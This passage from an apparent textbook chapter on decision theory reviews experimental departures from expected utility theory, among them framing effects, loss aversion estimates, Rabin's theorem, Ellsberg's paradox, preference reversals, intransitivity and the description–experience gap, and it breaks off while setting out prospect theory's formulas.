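The leading alternatives to expected utility theory, including prospect theory in its standard forms, do not allow the most common combination. McGranaghan and colleagues therefore propose a model in which people care about a lottery's "upside potential". A person first decides which outcomes count as winning, and then considers both the chance of winning something and the value of what they might win. The value of a lottery L is

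V(L) = expected utility of L + W × (p₁v(x₁) + p₂v(x₂) + …),

where W is the total probability of winning something, the sum runs over the winning outcomes only, and v is a second function that gives the value of each win. In these experiments, any positive amount counts as a win.

Suppose u and v both equal the amount of money. A is then worth 15 + 1 × 15 = 30, and B is worth 0.5H + 0.5 × 0.5H = 0.75H, so H must be $40 to make B as good as A. The agent is cautious because B's risk of paying nothing lowers both factors in the second term, the chance of winning and the average prize. When the chances of winning in A and B are multiplied by r to give C and D, the expected utility term is multiplied by r, but the second term is multiplied by r². This weakens the agent's caution and produces a common ratio effect, in which D needs an H of only about $32.70 to match C.

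The mixture B′ is attractive because it keeps a 90% chance of winning something and adds a chance at a much larger prize. B′ needs about $37.90, less than B does. The simple version predicts a preference for mixtures, but a much weaker one than participants showed, and it predicts a standard common consequence effect where they showed the reverse. v has to curve to fit the data better. McGranaghan and colleagues estimated v from their 60 average valuations and found an S-shape, in which each extra dollar adds more value than the last at first and less later. A flexible version with five parameters explained 76% of the variation in those averages, and a smooth curve with three parameters explained 52%.

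The model allows only seven of the 13 combinations of the three attitudes that a person with transitive preferences could have. These seven cover an estimated 81% of participants' underlying preferences once noise is removed. But the researchers built the model after seeing the data, and both the curve and the 81% come from that same data. The model is also hard to reconcile with several older experiments that found a common ratio effect between lotteries of equal expected value. It can reproduce this effect only if u curves upwards, which economists rarely assume.

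A fairer test would use a prediction that the experiment did not examine. Suppose an experimenter mixes A and B each with the same chance of winning H. Independence implies that the choice between them should not change, while the upside-potential model predicts that people will become more cautious.

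## Framing, gains and losses, and loss aversion

Expected utility theory assumes, though its four axioms don't state it, that a person should choose the same way when the same options are described differently. Researchers call this assumption description invariance, and they call it a framing effect when the description alone changes a person's choice. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, point out that theorists rarely list invariance as something to test. Theorists define options as outcomes with probabilities, and new wording changes neither, so an agent who preferred a lottery under one description to the same lottery under another would be preferring it to itself.

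Tversky and Kahneman rank the theory's assumptions by how hard they are to give up. Many theorists have abandoned independence in response to Allais, and some have abandoned transitivity. Invariance and dominance (the rule against taking an option that is worse in some circumstances and better in none) are harder to give up, because a theory that dropped either could hardly be called a theory of rational choice. Theorists therefore can't accommodate these failures by relaxing an axiom.

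### One choice in two versions

Kahneman and Tversky (1979) tested invariance directly with a pair of problems. One group imagined receiving 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, then chose between two ways of gaining more. Another group imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between two ways of losing some of it.

| Bonus | Safe option | Risky option | Share taking the safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
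| 1,000 | Gain 500 | 50% chance of gaining 1,000, otherwise nothing | 84% |
| 2,000 | Lose 500 | 50% chance of losing 1,000, otherwise nothing | 31% |

With the bonus included, both groups faced the same choice between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Kahneman and Tversky attributed the reversal to an isolation effect, in which people ignore what the options share and compare the rest. Independence also requires an agent to ignore a shared prize, but only one that would arrive *instead of* the outcomes being compared. The bonus arrives together with them, so an agent who cares about total wealth has to count it.

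Noise is a much weaker explanation here than for the common ratio effect. The two versions have the same final outcomes and probabilities, so errors of a constant size would produce the same choice shares in both groups.

Tversky and Kahneman later ran a version with smaller sums. One group started with a $300 bonus and the other with $500, but both chose between ending up with $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500. The safe option drew 72% of the first group, for whom it was a $100 gain, and 36% of the second, for whom it was a $100 loss. In extra questions, making people $200 richer had little or no effect, so the larger bonus can't explain the difference. Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, repeated this pair of problems in a preregistered study of about 500 Americans online, and the shares were 84% and 44%. Most people still chose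 the gamble in the loss version, but by a smaller majority than in the original.

### Lives saved and lives lost

The most famous framing problem concerns an imaginary disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One group of 152 students chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the other there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. The certain option was chosen by 72% of the first group but only 22% of the second, with the other 78% choosing the gamble.

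In 2014 the Many Labs project, a collaboration that repeated well-known psychology experiments, gave the problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, at roughly half its original size.

The two descriptions may not be fully equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, and a reader might take it to mean at least 200, which would make the certain programme better than its counterpart in the other version. The problems about money are less vivid, but they are better evidence on whether people violate invariance, because a reader is unlikely to take "a sure gain of $100" to mean $100 or more.

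Framing also affects careful and trained readers. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which respondents compared surgery and radiation for lung cancer. The share favouring radiation was 18% when the statistics gave the number of patients still alive at each stage, and 44% when they gave the number who had died. The shift was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients at a clinic. Tversky and Kahneman also showed some people both versions of the disease problem and discussed the conflict with them. Many still wanted to avoid risk in one version and take it in the other, even though they also wanted their answers to agree.

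### How a frame can cost money, or restore consistency

Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then make both:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most took the sure gain (84%) and the risky loss (87%), and 73% chose both. Together, these two choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the combined lotteries, everybody picked the better one.

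In another of their problems, the framing brought people's choices back into line with independence. In one version of the running example, 78% preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. In a second version, only 42% preferred a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45. A third version had two stages. Players had a 75% chance of going out with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a choice between the sure $30 and the 80% chance of $45, and they had to choose before the first stage. Their overall chances of winning were again 25% and 20%, yet 74% chose the $30. Tversky and Kahneman call this the pseudo-certainty effect, because people treat the $30 as certain although they may never reach the second stage. As in Conlisk's staged version of Allais's problem, participants ignored the shared part once the description separated it out. The majority preference was the same in the first and third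 versions, but it reversed between the second and third, which offer the same lotteries.

### Which patterns break an axiom

A person's reference point is the level from which they count outcomes as gains or losses. It is usually what they have now, but a bonus, an expectation or a choice of words can move it. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) give the example of a $20 bet on a coin toss. People ordinarily see the bet as a chance to win or lose $20, whereas a person with wealth W who thought in terms of total wealth would see a choice between W and an even chance of W + $20 or W − $20.

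People's attitudes to risk tend to reverse when losses replace gains of the same size, which is called the reflection effect. In the running example, most people chose A, the sure 3,000, over B, the 80% chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky turned these gains into losses, 92% preferred the gamble to the sure loss, although the gamble loses 200 more on average. The pattern often changes when the probability of winning or losing is small, as with lottery tickets and insurance.

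Loss aversion is a separate tendency to weigh a loss more than an equal gain. The parameter λ measures its size. Suppose an agent gives each dollar gained a weight of 1 and each dollar lost a weight of λ = 2, and its value function is otherwise linear. It accepts a 50–50 bet only if the possible gain is more than twice the possible loss.

This agent satisfies all four axioms as long as outcomes are defined as changes in wealth, since its utility function is a straight line with a kink at zero. The reflection effect doesn't violate any axiom under that definition either. Winning 3,000 and losing 3,000 are different outcomes, and the theory allows utility to curve one way for gains and the other way for losses.

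Loss aversion conflicts with a single utility function over *total* wealth. Such a function could have a kink at, say, $50,000. But if an agent with that much wealth won $10,000, the kink would stay at $50,000, and the agent would no longer give small losses extra weight. A loss-averse person's kink moves to the new wealth level, so the same lottery over final wealth can look good from one starting point and bad from another.

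Whether the isolation pair violates the axioms also depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is a change measured from after the bonus, then gaining 500 and losing 500 are different outcomes, and a person who plays safe in one version and gambles in the other breaks no axiom. This defence requires treating 1,500 reached by a gain as a different outcome from 1,500 reached by a loss. It does not work for the paired bets, where most people ended up $10 worse off whether outcomes are counted as changes or as totals.

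People also often use loss aversion to explain reversals that it can't produce. The agent with λ = 2 is indifferent between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000, and between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. The reversal occurs only if the second 500 matters less than the first, for both gains and losses. λ affects only choices that involve both gains and losses, which is why experimenters measure it with mixed bets. A later section gives the formula that prospect theory uses to combine loss aversion with this diminishing sensitivity.

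### Rabin's calibration theorem

Economists long explained reluctance to take small bets by the curvature of utility over total wealth. Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that this explanation has absurd consequences. Suppose a person's utility for wealth is concave and, at every level of wealth, they turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. Then they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount at all. In *What can we infer about someone who rejects a 50:50 bet*, Collins illustrates this with a person who would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $1 billion.

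To prove this, let s be the average utility per dollar of the next $110 the person might gain. Because the person refuses the bet, the last $100 they own must be worth at least 1.1s per dollar on average. The utility curve is concave, so the same is true of the last $110. The person refuses the bet at every wealth level, so the argument repeats, and average utility per dollar falls by a factor of at least 1.1 with each further $110 of wealth.

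Unlimited gains are therefore worth at most

110s × (1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + …) = 1,210s,

while losing $990, or nine blocks of $110, costs at least

110s × (1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹) ≈ 1,643s.

Under expected utility theory, a person who always refuses an even bet to lose $1,000 or win $1,050 must also refuse an even bet to lose $20,000 or win any sum, however large.

The argument depends heavily on the condition "at every wealth level", which an ordinary utility function doesn't meet. For example, an agent whose utility is the square root of its total wealth refuses the $100 bet only when it owns less than about $551. But the standard explanation still fails under a weaker condition. If someone refuses the bet at every wealth level below $300,000, then when they own $290,000 they must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million.

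Rabin's theorem rules out combining expected utility, outcomes defined as total wealth, and a steady dislike of small favourable bets, but it does not challenge the axioms themselves. An agent that evaluates changes in wealth, with λ = 1.2 and no other curvature, refuses a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 but accepts one to lose $1,000 or gain $1,300. Loss aversion can therefore explain why people refuse small favourable bets without implying that they would also refuse absurdly favourable large ones, which is much of its appeal to economists.

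### Repeating the 1979 problems

The original participants were students and faculty in three countries, and between 64 and 141 people answered each problem. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of the 20 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. In the pooled data, 16 of the 17 results matched the originals, as did 12 of 13 contrasts, the comparisons between problems that matter most to the theory. When each country was analyzed separately, 81% of the possible effects were statistically significant in the original direction, and 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

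Only the running example's choice between C and D failed to replicate, with the original majority for D becoming a 51% to 49% split. Most people still preferred A to B, so the shares moved in the direction the common ratio effect predicts. But the majority did not flip, so the result would not be a violation under the strong paired choice test. The isolation pair replicated in both versions.

An Italian study complicates that last result. Cicerale, Blanzieri and Sacco (2022), in *How does decision-making change during challenging times?*, gave students a larger version of the isolation pair, in which both problems came to a choice between €6,000 for certain and an even chance of €4,000 or €8,000. They surveyed 134 students after the Paris attacks of November 2015, 176 during Italy's first Covid-19 lockdown and 140 after the reopening. In each group about three-quarters took the sure gain,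 but most also took the sure loss (57%, 66% and 68% respectively).

Cicerale and colleagues suggest that the stress of a crisis made people more cautious about both gains and losses, but their own comparison gives reason to doubt this. In the 19-country data, 42% of 18- to 25-year-olds took the sure loss. Among the 117 Italians in that age group, the figure was 58%, even though the survey had nothing to do with a crisis. The students' answers also showed no relation to how worried they were about the pandemic. Some lasting difference between national samples could explain much of the result.

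### How large is loss aversion?

For many years, the usual estimate of the loss aversion coefficient λ was 2.25. That figure comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study of 25 graduate students, who made choices without real payoffs. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. It estimated a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

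The narrow interval describes uncertainty about the mean, and the individual estimates vary far more. In the working-paper version, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) report estimates from 0.04 to 23.46, with the middle half between about 1.3 and 2.4 and about 94% above 1. Some of the spread arises because some estimates are means and others are medians. A few people with very large values of λ pull up a sample's mean, and where studies reported both, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. Differences in method and sample that the researchers could code explained only 14% of the variation between estimates.

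Two earlier, narrower meta-analyses found less loss aversion. One covered 33 studies of consumers choosing between brands, and its basic model gave an estimate of 1.49. The other, by Lukasz Walasek and colleagues, fitted a single model to the raw data from 17 articles on mixed bets and found an average of 1.31. At that value, a person needs a possible gain of about $131 to risk $100 on a coin toss, compared with $225 at the traditional figure.

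### Is it partly a product of the experiments?

Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, make the strongest recent case that the textbook account of loss aversion is too simple. They measured loss aversion in representative samples totaling 3,000 American adults, who played for real money. About half were *loss tolerant*, meaning they weighted losses less than equal gains (λ below 1).

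In one question that shows the pattern, participants chose between nothing and a bet with an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The bet loses a dollar on average, and someone whose utility is otherwise linear accepts it only if their λ is below 0.83. Among the general public, 60% accepted, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists who tried to predict the results were nearly right about the students but expected only 30% of the public to accept.

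A general taste for gambling doesn't explain why the public was less cautious than the students about losses, because the public was more cautious about gains. When no loss was possible, only 39% of the public preferred an even chance of $15 to a sure $5.90, compared with 49% of the students. Chapman and colleagues considered whether people felt they were playing with the experimenters' money and so saw a loss as merely a smaller gain, but a model built on that idea fitted the choices very poorly. The measure of loss tolerance also predicted behaviour outside the survey: loss-tolerant people were more likely to have gambled recently and held more of their assets in stocks.

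Earlier studies found much more loss aversion partly because they used students. Loss aversion was more common among people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability, as students tend to. The choice of bets also contributed. Chapman and colleagues cite an earlier survey of the general population that reported a median λ of 2.38. Its participants saw 56 lotteries, none with a negative expected value, so the survey could not identify people who were strongly loss tolerant.

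Offering a wider range of gains than losses can also inflate λ. Suppose an experiment offers gains of $10 to $40 and losses of $5 to $20. A participant who isn't loss averse, but accepts the bets that look better than average for the session, will accept when the gain is more than about twice the loss, and the experimenter will record a λ of about 2. Experiments in which refusing a bet keeps the status quo have a similar weakness, because reluctance to act looks the same as a dislike of losing.

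The size of the stakes matters too. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that people usually find a 50-50 bet to win or lose the same sum less attractive as the sum grows. A possible loss of $12 is small for most American adults, and the 60% who accepted that bet might well refuse to risk losing $1,200 for a chance to win $1,000.

The defence of the larger estimates rests mainly on the breadth of the evidence. Brown and colleagues reject the possibility that the true λ is about 1 and that journals have favoured higher values, partly because unpublished papers gave estimates only about 0.27 lower than published ones. That puts the unpublished estimates at roughly 1.7, which the researchers treat as a lower bound. But only 20 of the 150 papers were unpublished, and comparing them with the rest can't reveal a bias that all the papers share, such as a habit of offering gains larger than the losses.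 The researchers' statistical comparison does not include the range of gains and losses on offer.

The two sets of findings also conflict on who is more loss averse. In the meta-analysis, samples of the general population showed more loss aversion than university students did, while Chapman and colleagues found the reverse. The economist Colin Camerer is an author of both papers, so the conflict is not between rival camps. Chapman and colleagues say that their results are consistent with the key insights of prospect theory, because their participants did treat gains and losses differently, even if many of them gave gains more weight. But the use of λ = 2 as a constant of human nature has become hard to defend. It is a fair summary of what experimenters have measured, mostly in students, but it may be about twice the right figure for the typical American adult facing a bet of a few dollars.

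## Ambiguity, preference reversals, intransitive choices and learning from experience

In most of the experiments described so far, a person reads the outcomes and their exact probabilities, then chooses one of two options. Other departures from expected utility theory appear when experimenters hide some of the probabilities, ask for a price instead of a choice, present several options in different pairs, or let people learn the odds by trying the options.

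### Bets with unknown probabilities

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and a person chooses first between the top two bets below and then between the bottom two:

| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
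| Black | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 |

People usually bet on red in the first pair and on "black or yellow" in the second, the two bets with known chances of winning (1/3 and 2/3). The chance of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of drawing "red or yellow" anything from 1/3 to 1. Economists call this preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion.

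No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Let b and y be the probabilities the person assigns to black and yellow, so that b + y = 2/3. Preferring red to black requires b < 1/3. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow requires b + y > 1/3 + y, so b > 1/3. Changing the utility function doesn't remove the contradiction, because every bet has the same two payoffs.

The choices violate the axioms that Leonard Savage published in 1954 for bets without given probabilities. They don't violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which apply to lotteries with given probabilities. Savage proved that an agent who satisfies his axioms acts as if it had a utility function and a single set of probabilities of its own. One of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, is the counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom: if two bets pay the same in some event, that shared payment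 should not affect the choice between them. The two bets in each of Ellsberg's pairs pay the same if the ball is yellow, so an agent who ignores the yellow column must choose red both times or black both times.

Many theories of ambiguity aversion let the agent consider several sets of probabilities. The most cautious version judges each bet by its worst case. The worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 1/3 for red or yellow and 2/3 for black or yellow, so the agent makes the usual choices of red over black and black or yellow over red or yellow. A milder version puts a weight α on the worst case and 1 − α on the best. When α is 1/2, the agent behaves as if black and yellow were equally likely, and the theory reduces to expected utility.

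Two choices from one urn test very little of Savage's theory. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested the whole theory using 50 investment decisions that each of 154 people had made in an earlier experiment. For each decision, participants divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. They knew that one account had a 1/3 chance of paying out, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two. The prices of the accounts changed between decisions. Another 168 people had done the same task knowing that each account had a 1/3 chance.

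The researchers scored each participant by how far every budget would have to shrink before the choices fitted a given theory. A score of 0.95 means that inconsistency wasted up to 5% of the budget. Choices were about as consistent with expected utility under uncertainty as under risk, with no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores. But none of the 154 participants fitted expected utility perfectly, and only 29% scored above 0.9.

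Allowing several sets of probabilities raised the share of participants scoring above 0.9 to 68%. A more permissive theory always fits at least as well, so Dembo and colleagues checked the gain against simulated participants who treated the three accounts as equally likely but made random errors. Real participants' scores rose more than the simulated ones. One real participant almost always bought equal amounts of the two uncertain accounts, so the unknown split made no difference to the payoff. This person scored 0.66 for expected utility and 0.93 once the theory allowed several sets of probabilities.

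Ambiguity aversion was mild on average, with a best-fitting α slightly above 1/2, and nearly every participant's α was below 0.65. The model with α described 43% of participants better, while 45% were closer to a model that keeps one set of equal probabilities and relaxes other parts of expected utility.

The main concern about these measurements is that they may understate ambiguity aversion. Experimenters often pay for one decision picked at random, which lets participants remove the ambiguity. Someone who bets on black in one decision and on yellow in another, each with an even chance of counting, wins with probability ½b + ½y, where b and y are the chances of drawing black and yellow. This equals 1/3 whatever the mix of the two colors in the urn. In an experiment cited by Dembo and colleagues, this payment method roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's problem. They argue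 that their own data are less affected, because few people could coordinate 50 decisions whose prices they did not know in advance.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90 both have an expected value of $9. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people choose the bet they are more likely to win from such a pair but put a higher price on the bet with the larger prize, a pattern called preference reversal. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor incentives or some other flaw in the experiments caused the reversals. In 1979 they repeated the work with real payments and tighter controls, and the reversals persisted.

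Suppose a person chooses the likelier bet over the long shot, but prices the likelier bet at $8 and the long shot at $12. If those prices are certainty equivalents, the person is indifferent between the long shot and $12, prefers $12 to $8, and is indifferent between $8 and the likelier bet. Transitivity then implies that they prefer the long shot, which contradicts their choice. Either their preferences are intransitive, or they have different preferences when pricing and when choosing, or the prices are not certainty equivalents.

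The last possibility is the most serious objection to treating reversals as evidence of anything new. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure draws a random offer, so naming a price means choosing a compound lottery, with some chance of selling the bet and otherwise keeping it. An agent who satisfies independence can consider each possible offer separately and so does best by naming its true valuation, but an agent who violates independence might do better by naming another price. A preference reversal could therefore be another violation of independence, even if the agent's preferences are transitive.

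That explanation can't cover experiments that simply ask for a price, with no random offer. Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, gave 158 students the four lotteries of the running example with imaginary dollars. Each student chose within the two pairs, stated a minimum selling price for each lottery, and rated each one on a scale from a sad face to a happy face. About half used a five-point rating scale, which produced many ties, and the rest used a fine-grained slider. The table shows which lotteries came out ahead in each task:

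| Preferred lotteries | Choices (158 people) | Prices (158 people) | Slider ratings (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C (both safer) | 34% | 12% | 77% |
| B and D (both higher in expected value) | 8% | 28% | 3% |
| A and D (common ratio effect) | 47% | 14% | 7% |
| B and C (reverse effect) | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| Tie in at least one pair | 9% | 37% | 11% |

The most common pattern was to show the common ratio effect when choosing, follow expected value when pricing and be consistently cautious when rating. In the first pair, 41% of the students chose the sure 3,000 but put a higher price on the 80% chance of 4,000. Calculating expected values may explain much of this, since the median price of every lottery equalled its expected value and 22 students priced all four that way. That calculation could not produce the classic reversals, because the two bets in those have about the same expected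 value.

Schneider and Shor emphasise that none of the 158 students showed the common ratio effect in all three tasks. This is not very surprising, because only seven showed it in their ratings. If each student's answers in the three tasks were unrelated, the expected number of students showing it in all three would be about 0.5. The change in the most common pattern between tasks is the stronger result. It also complicates the dispute over valuation tests in the section on the common ratio effect. That dispute centred on noise, but people may show the effect in choices and not in prices because they approach the two tasks differently.

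*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, cites a 1990 study showing that repeated decisions with feedback can eliminate preference reversals. People are thus most likely to contradict their own choices when they price a bet once and never see it played.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Amos Tversky looked for direct violations of transitivity in 1969. He used five lotteries. The first offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and each later one raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by $0.25, ending with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. He suspected that some people ignore the difference between two chances of winning when it is small and take the larger prize, but otherwise take the likelier prize. Such a person prefers each lottery to the next one in the series, but prefers the last lottery to the first.

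*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes Tversky's experiment. Eighteen students took a preliminary test, and Tversky invited back the eight whose answers fitted the rule. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose 20 times between the lotteries in every possible pair, and played one chosen lottery for real money at the end of each session. Nobody answered the same way every time, so Tversky defined a preference as a majority of choices. By his test, five of the eight had intransitive preferences.

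Two problems emerged later. A 1985 reanalysis found an error in Tversky's statistics, and after correcting it found a significant violation for only one of the eight. The more fundamental objection is that circular majorities don't require circular preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate this with a professor who meets a student at whichever of two proposed places is nearer. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and her rankings of the places by distance are:

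- Monday: alumni centre, library, coffee shop
- Wednesday: library, coffee shop, alumni centre
- Friday: coffee shop, alumni centre, library

Over many weeks, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though each individual choice follows a transitive ranking.

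Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether *any* mixture of transitive rankings could produce the observed percentages. Let P(x,y) be the share of choices of x over y. Whenever a person's current ranking puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z, so for every three options the shares must satisfy

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

The professor passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time and x over z only 70% of the time fails, with a total of 1.1, even though their majority choices are transitive. Like the model that Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer for the common ratio effect, this one lets utilities vary from moment to moment.

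Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that failures of this test are no more common than chance would produce. They also criticise the popular shortcut of counting the circles in people's answers. Reversing a single pair in a perfect ranking of 102 options can create just one circle of three if the two options are close together in the ranking, but it creates 100 if they are at opposite ends.

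But the evidence for transitivity is not conclusive. Ranyard and colleagues pooled Tversky's study with two replications and calculated that the mixture of transitive rankings fitted poorly for 9% of participants, at a threshold that chance alone should cross at most 2% of the time. Bayesian analyses, which compare how well rival models predict the data, found strong evidence against the mixture for three of Tversky's eight participants and for about a quarter of participants in four replications. "Strong" overstates this evidence, because the cut-off Ranyard and colleagues report requires the data to be only a little over three times as likely under a model that allows circular preferences.

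Ranyard and colleagues also fitted models of how circular preferences might arise. In one, people compare prizes with prizes and chances with chances, then weigh the two differences against each other. A version of this model that allows intransitive choices had the best support for about 20% of participants. A minority of people may therefore have truly circular preferences among lotteries that Tversky designed to produce them.

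The investment data support the same conclusion for ordinary choices. The vast majority of the inconsistencies that Dembo and colleagues found, including most of the longer circles, contain a direct conflict between two decisions, in which a participant chose one allocation when another was affordable and later chose the second when the first was affordable. Only 25 of the 154 participants had any longer circle without such a conflict.

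### Learning the odds from experience

People seldom read the probabilities of what might happen to them. They learn from what has happened before, and the lesson can differ from the description. Hertwig and colleagues gave six problems to 100 students in Israel. Half read the options on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click them as often as they liked, each click showing one outcome drawn at random from that option. When they felt ready, they chose one option to play for real points, worth two cents each. Each percentage below comes from 25 students:

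| First option | Second option | Chose first option: described | Chose first option: sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |

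In every problem, the students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. The first two rows are the running example on a smaller scale. Most students who read the descriptions showed the usual common ratio pattern, choosing the sure 3 in the first row and the 20% chance of 4 in the second. Among those who sampled, the majority preferred the opposite option in each row, but the second majority was narrow, and the difference between the groups in that row was not statistically significant.

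Much of the gap comes from which outcomes people happen to see. The typical student clicked only 15 times across both buttons, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with a 10% chance of 32, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32 at all. Small samples tend to under-represent rare events even when the sampling is fair. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of some outcome, about 392 will see it fewer than the expected two times, and only about 323 will see it more than twice.

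Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, attribute to Fox and Hadar the objection that the gap may reflect sampling error rather than how people weigh the outcomes they know of. If so, the gap isn't a departure from expected utility. A student who has seen seven zeros and no 32 has good reason to take the sure 3, and no axiom requires them to guess at a prize they have never seen.

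Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig examined the objection with more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points when they counted choices that gave rare outcomes less weight, and 13.4 points when they counted choices that conflicted with prospect theory's predictions. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe. When both options were risky, it nearly vanished on the first measure and shrank considerably on the second. The 36-point average in the original experiment was therefore unusually large.

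Wulff and colleagues found that sampling error was the largest single cause of the gap. In 36% of the sampled problems, at least one possible outcome never came up in the samples people drew. To test whether a gap remained without sampling error, they selected the 3,681 cases in which the frequencies a person saw were within 10% of the true probabilities. A gap remained, and it appeared in five of the six problems that had enough such cases to analyse separately.

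Experiments designed to reduce or remove sampling error also find a gap, averaging 14.8 points but ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. Their methods have side effects, however. Some experimenters show one person's sample to someone else as a written description, but if the first person never saw the 32, the second faces a trivial choice between a certain 0 and a certain 3. Others require 100 draws, which changes how people search. Because the studies also used different problems, nobody yet knows what fraction of the gap is due to sampling error. Giving extra weight to the latest draws might explain some of the rest, but only 10 of the 21 studies that looked for this habit found it.

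*The description-experience gap* (Viúdez, Keating and Arantes, 2021), a second meta-analysis, focused on experiments in which every draw counts towards the participant's earnings and found similar results, so the gap does not depend on letting people sample for free.

Experience can also bring choices closer to the simple rule of taking the option with the higher average payoff. In Wulff and colleagues' data, people who read descriptions typically took the option with the higher expected value 55% of the time. People who had sampled every possible outcome took the option with the higher average in their own sample 66% of the time, and those who had missed an outcome did so 89% of the time. One reason is that small samples exaggerate the difference between two options, making the choice look easier than it is.

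### Which effects are most robust

The difference between choices based on described odds and choices based on sampling has the broadest support of the four, at least when one option is safe. Preference reversals come second. They persisted despite a determined attempt to eliminate them, but feedback can make them disappear, and researchers still dispute what a stated price measures. Ambiguity aversion ranks third because it is mild on average and many people show little of it, though its existence is hardly in doubt. Intransitivity has the weakest support, which comes from a minority of participants and a set of lotteries built to produce it. A theory of how people choose can therefore assume transitive preferences with little loss of accuracy, but it must account for how people learned the odds and whether they were asked to choose or to state a price.

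## How prospect theory computes a choice and how well it predicts

Prospect theory is the best-known attempt to fit many of the patterns described so far into one formula. Kahneman and Tversky published it in 1979 and revised it in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) into cumulative prospect theory, the form most researchers now use. Like expected utility theory, it gives each lottery a number and predicts that a person takes the lottery with the larger number. But it values changes in wealth instead of total wealth and replaces each probability with a weight.

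### From a lottery to a number

A person first chooses a reference point and restates every outcome as a gain or loss from it. In the running example, the reference point is what the person already owns, so A is a gain of 3,000. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that no formal theory of this step, called framing, exists, so a researcher has to judge from the wording of a problem what people will count as a loss.

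Each change x then gets a value:

v(x) = x^α for a gain, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for a loss

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these parameters separately for each of their 25 participants. The median α was 0.88 for both gains and losses. Because this exponent is below 1, sensitivity diminishes as gains or losses grow. The median λ was 2.25, though later studies of loss aversion have questioned this figure.

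Next, the person converts each probability p into a weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

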